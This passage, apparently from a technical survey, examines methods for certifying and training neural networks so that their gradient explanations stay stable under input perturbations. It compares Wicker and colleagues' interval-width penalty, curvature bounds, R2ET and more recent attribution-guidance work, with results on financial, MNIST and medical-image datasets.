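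The statement should also include the region, as the formal scheme of Günther and colleagues does. Their extended explanation consists of the gradient, a radius and a stability value. If no valid pair of the last two exists, both are marked as missing.

A report on many inputs should also name the verifier and the timeout, and give the shares proved, refuted and left unknown, because verifiers differ in which problems they solve. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2023) used five complete verifiers to check the robustness of predictions, with ε fixed at 0.012. Of 2,500 problems with ReLU networks trained on MNIST, 1,913 were solved by at least one verifier but only 42 by all five. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 972 and 0. Counting every unsolved problem as unstable would therefore lead to very different conclusions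 about the same networks, depending on the verifier.

The most useful addition is to publish a and b for each input at several radii, which takes one attack (for a) and one bound (for b) per radius. Readers can then try any δ. Inputs with b at or below δ pass, inputs with a above δ fail, and the rest are unknown until someone runs a search.

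## Training networks whose gradients can be certified over larger regions

In an ordinary deep network, the quick bound on how much the gradient varies is usually far above any useful δ, and lowering it by splitting is slow. Training can instead produce a network whose quick bound is already small. Wicker and colleagues proposed a training loss for this in 2022 and presented it at ICLR in 2023.

### A penalty on the width of the gradient box

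The loss adds one term to the usual one:

total loss = ordinary loss + α(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_d)

Here δᵢ is the width of the certified range of the i-th derivative over a box of radius εₜ around the training input, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The interval method works here because it is fast enough to run at every training step and its bounds are differentiable, so training can reduce them like any other loss. A second setting, γₜ, lets each weight vary by a given percentage, which protects the explanation against small changes to the network.

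The penalty is zero only if every derivative is constant on the box. The network is then affine on each training box, and the linear estimate f(x₀) + g(x₀)·(x − x₀) from the training input x₀ is exact. If the explanation is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss instead of a score, a ReLU network reaches zero penalty only if the differences between the class scores are also constant on each box, because the loss curves wherever those differences change.

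With one hidden layer, only unstable units, those that switch on or off within the box, contribute to δᵢ. Each adds the product of its absolute input weight for feature i and its absolute output weight. For example, suppose f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with a training input of 0.75 and εₜ = 0.3. The box runs from 0.45 to 1.05, only the second unit is unstable, and the width δ₁ is 1. Moving the kink from 0.5 to just below 0.45 would remove the penalty. But a small move inside the box leaves the slope range at [0, 1], so the penalty's gradient with respect to the kink's position is zero. Shrinking the unit's weights does reduce the penalty. Training therefore weakens unstable units, and the classification comes to depend on units that stay on, which together compute an affine function.

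Wicker and colleagues illustrate the effect on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points that no straight line can separate. As εₜ grows, the curved boundary between the classes straightens, and in the extreme case the classifier is linear everywhere. This happens because larger boxes overlap, and if the gradient is constant on each of two overlapping boxes, it must be the same on both. Increasing γₜ also straightens the boundary.

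### Loans, digits and medical images

The experiments compare attack robustness with certified robustness. Attack robustness is the share of test inputs on which an attack fails to produce its target explanation. Certified robustness is the share on which the bounds prove that no attack can succeed.

| Data | Unwanted explanation | Training radius εₜ | Reported loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
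| Adult, German Credit | Gender among the top five features | Not stated | None |
| MNIST | A patch near a corner | Varied | About 2% per 0.01 of εₜ |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | A patch near a corner | 0.01 | 3% |
| DermaMNIST (skin conditions) | A patch near a corner | 0.01 | 5% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | Not stated | 0.01 | 20% |

For the financial data, Wicker and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units to predict a person's income bracket (Adult) or credit rating (German Credit). On Adult, attacks succeeded against ordinary networks and networks trained with a penalty on gradient size at randomly perturbed inputs. On German Credit, the networks were generally harder to attack. On both datasets, only networks trained with the new loss could be certified.

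They tested the skin and X-ray networks at a radius of 0.025, two and a half times the training radius, and again only the new loss gave useful certificates. The ordinary X-ray network mostly resisted attacks but had no certificates, and its certified widths averaged 10.2 per pixel over 100 test images. Training for certified predictions reduced this average considerably, and the new loss reduced it by about another factor of 100. On BloodMNIST, certified robustness rose from 0% to 73%, but accuracy fell more than on any other dataset.

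The new loss makes certificates available at larger radii, but its advantage over other methods depends on the test radius. In tests at smaller radii, 0.0125 on MNIST and 0.02 on the X-rays, the penalty on gradient size also produced some certificates. That penalty shrinks the weights, which narrows the gradient bounds as a side effect.

### The certificate for every possible MNIST image

The proof at ε = 1.0 rules out all twenty corner patches as targets for every possible MNIST image, but it doesn't show that the gradient stays within a small δ.

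The requirement is loose because an explanation counts as a match only if it closely resembles a patch. If the difference is a sum of squares, a single derivative below 0.8 inside the patch of ones is enough to prevent a match, since (1 − 0.8)² equals the threshold τ of 0.04. Ruling out a match then requires an upper bound below 0.8 on the derivative for only one pixel per patch, and the other derivatives can take any value.

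The paper calls its measure the mean squared error, but the experiment can't have averaged over all 784 pixels. If it had, an explanation of all zeros would have an error of only 25/784 = 0.032 against every five-by-five patch and would count as a match, so a network with small gradients would fail the test. The threshold presumably applies on some other scale.

Placing the patches in the corners also helps, because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image and the corner pixels are almost always black. A first-layer weight that multiplies a black pixel doesn't affect the classification, so shrinking it doesn't raise the ordinary loss, and the penalty pushes it towards zero. A convolutional network uses the same first-layer weights at every position, so it can't shrink those for the corners separately. This may be why the result at ε = 1.0 covers only the fully connected network. Patches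 in the centre of the image would be a harder test.

### Penalties on curvature

Before this loss existed, Dombrowski and colleagues had proposed training with softplus units and a penalty on the Hessian. The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero wherever it is defined, so the penalty has no effect without a smooth activation function. The penalty also measures curvature only at the training inputs, so the gradient can still change quickly elsewhere. A low penalty therefore makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that the explanations are stable.

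A penalty on a proven upper limit for the curvature does lead to proofs. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive a number K from the weights such that the Hessian of the difference between two class scores never exceeds K in size, for any input. Their aim was to certify predictions, but K also gives a domain certificate for the gradient of that difference, with δ = Kε if ε is a Euclidean distance. They added K to the training loss of sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST:

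| Layers | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 95.2% |

Like other bounds computed only from the weights, K gets looser as the network gets deeper. Without the penalty, the method could not certify any of the four-layer network's predictions. A weaker penalty than the one in the table raised the certified share to 90% and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

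*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) computes such a bound layer by layer for a wider range of networks. On CIFAR-10, its penalty left the accuracy of a six-layer fully connected network at 62%, but reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 80% to 61%. The paper also computes an "anchored" bound, which limits how fast the gradient can change between one fixed input and any other. Multiplying the anchored bound by ε gives a ball certificate, while the ordinary bound gives a domain certificate. The anchored bounds were much smaller on MNIST networks, as expected for a weaker property. Neither paper tests explanations.

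A network can lower its curvature simply by shrinking all its scores. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) avoids this by measuring curvature as the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient. This ratio doesn't change when all scores shrink by the same factor.

### Protecting the ranking

Even when curvature is low, a small change in the input can reorder two features whose derivatives are nearly equal. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces R2ET, a training method that adds to the Hessian penalty a term rewarding a large gap between the derivatives of the top k features and those of the rest.

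They tested it with an attack that tries to push features out of the top k, where k is 8 for the Adult data and 50 for the others. The table shows the percentage of top features that remained:

| Training | Adult | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD (brain networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Estimated Hessian penalty | 87.1 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
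| Adversarial training | 68.4 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

The gap term clearly helps on the brain networks, but on the two image datasets the Hessian penalty alone does about as well. On Adult, softplus does better than both. The results also depend on the attack. An attack that maximised the squared change in the explanation left 81.1% of the ordinary brain network's top features in place, compared with 45.5% under the attack used here.

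R2ET doesn't produce certificates, despite the word "provable" in the paper's title. Its theory concerns the average gap over nearby inputs and the number of steps a particular attack needs, so it doesn't rule out a few nearby inputs with unstable explanations. The lower limit on the average gap uses the Hessian only at the original input, which fails for ReLU networks. At (0.51, 0.50) in the two-input network, the gradient of y₁ is (4, −2) and the Hessian is zero, so the formula gives a lower limit of 6. But the gap is zero on the other side of the diagonal, so any average that includes inputs there is below 6.

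Adversarial training can also improve stability without giving a proof. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines it with a filter that blurs the output of an early layer. This made explanations more stable than adversarial training alone, but accuracy was lower than with ordinary training, with 81% versus 91% on CIFAR-10 and 67% versus 96% on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet.

| Method | What training penalises | Proof about gradients |
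|---|---|---|
| Wicker and colleagues | Width of the gradient bounds around training inputs | Region certificate for each input where the bounds are tight enough |
| Singla and Feizi; Entesari and colleagues | Proven limit on curvature for all inputs | Domain certificate, for smooth activations only |
| Hessian penalty with softplus | Curvature at training inputs | None |
| R2ET | Small gaps in the ranking, and curvature at training inputs | None |
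| Adversarial training with blurring | Errors on attacked inputs | None |

### Is the network just nearly linear?

A linear model has a perfectly stable gradient, so one might object that the certificates come from removing the nonlinearity that made a neural network worth using. The zero-penalty optimum and the half-moons example both support this objection. Wicker and colleagues say nobody would use the extreme settings in practice, because a linear model performs too poorly.

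But a network can be affine on each training box without being affine overall. Suppose f has training inputs −0.5, 0.25 and 1, with εₜ = 0.2. Its gradient is 0 throughout the first and third boxes and 1 throughout the second. The penalty is zero, although f is not linear, because both kinks lie between the boxes. Even the closest MNIST test images lie far enough apart that boxes of radius 0.01 around them leave plenty of room for kinks, so the requirement itself doesn't force the network to be linear at that radius. The training method pushes the network toward being linear because it shrinks the weights of unstable units instead of moving their kinks out of the boxes.

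A linear classifier's accuracy is a useful benchmark for how much accuracy this training can reasonably give up. On MNIST a linear classifier is about 92% accurate, and the gradient of each score is the same for every image, so δ is 0 over the whole domain. If a network starts at 98% and loses 2 percentage points per 0.01 of εₜ, it falls to 92% at about εₜ = 0.03. Beyond that radius, the linear classifier would be both more accurate and more stable. Wicker and colleagues don't report this comparison for any of their datasets. It matters most for BloodMNIST, where the accuracy loss is 20%.

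Although the new loss lowers accuracy, it may make the explanations describe the network better. To test this, Wicker and colleagues trained biased networks on the financial data after giving a fraction p of the majority group a positive label and the same fraction of the minority group a negative one. For a given p, the sensitive feature accounted for more of the gradient's total size in networks trained with the new loss than in those trained without it. They suggest that local linearity makes the gradient a better guide to the network's behaviour, which is consistent with the fact that if a network is affine on a box, its gradient exactly predicts how its output changes within that box.

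The share may also be larger because these networks rely more on the sensitive feature, since the new loss changes the network as well as its explanation. Telling the two possible reasons apart would require changing only that feature for each person, measuring how much each network's output changes, and comparing the result with the explanation. Wicker and colleagues confirmed that changing the labels made the networks less fair, and they warn that their method can't replace a fairness audit.

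The finding also affects how to read the financial certificates, because a proof that gender never enters the top five is reassuring only if gender would have appeared there in a biased network. The bias tests support this for the financial data, where the new loss did not reduce accuracy. There is no comparable test for the medical images, where it reduced accuracy the most.

### Certified training since 2025

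Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, apply the penalty only to features that the network should ignore, which people or software mark in advance. In Decoy MNIST, for example, each digit comes with a patch whose shade reveals the label during training but not during testing. The certified version of the method varies only the marked features and bounds only the derivatives with respect to them, so the network can remain as nonlinear as necessary in the other features.

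The aim is to keep these derivatives small as well as steady, because a network could otherwise rely on the patch with a large but constant slope. (The printed formula for the certified version measures only how far they can move from their values at the training input, which misses that case.)

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified version | Certified width, ordinary | Certified width, certified version |
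|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 63.9% | 97.0% | 500 | 0.93 |
| Decoy DERM (skin images) | 50.3% | 78.2% | 6,700 | 1.3 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 82.0% | 85.4% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Plant | 70.8% | 82.7% | 4,000 | 89 |

The widths are for the marked features only, and the accuracy is an average over groups of test images. Accuracy rose on all four datasets, since ignoring a misleading feature helps when that feature stops predicting the label. The widths fell by a factor of more than 40 on three datasets but doubled on the fourth, ISIC. These results don't certify the whole explanation, because the derivatives with respect to the unmarked features remain unconstrained. On ImageNet photographs and film reviews, Ghitu and colleagues report only versions of the method that search for bad inputs by sampling or attack, which give no guarantee.

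Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, settle for a statistical guarantee that applies to any attribution method. They find that mildly smoothing the classifier gives a better balance of accuracy and stability than the heavy smoothing that earlier certificates needed. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey still list tight bounds on how much attributions can change as an open problem.

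According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), training networks for certified predictions using only guaranteed upper limits on the loss lowers accuracy too much, so the leading methods combine a loss on attacked inputs with a loss based on interval bounds. Training with bounds tighter than intervals usually gives worse results because they make the loss harder to minimise.

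The same idea would suit gradients. The penalty could combine the largest change an attack finds with the certified width, so loose bounds would put less pressure on the network to become linear. Ghitu and colleagues already train on each separately, but nobody seems to have published results for the combination. A network trained this way would probably have wider interval bounds, so certifying it would take a tighter verifier or more splitting.
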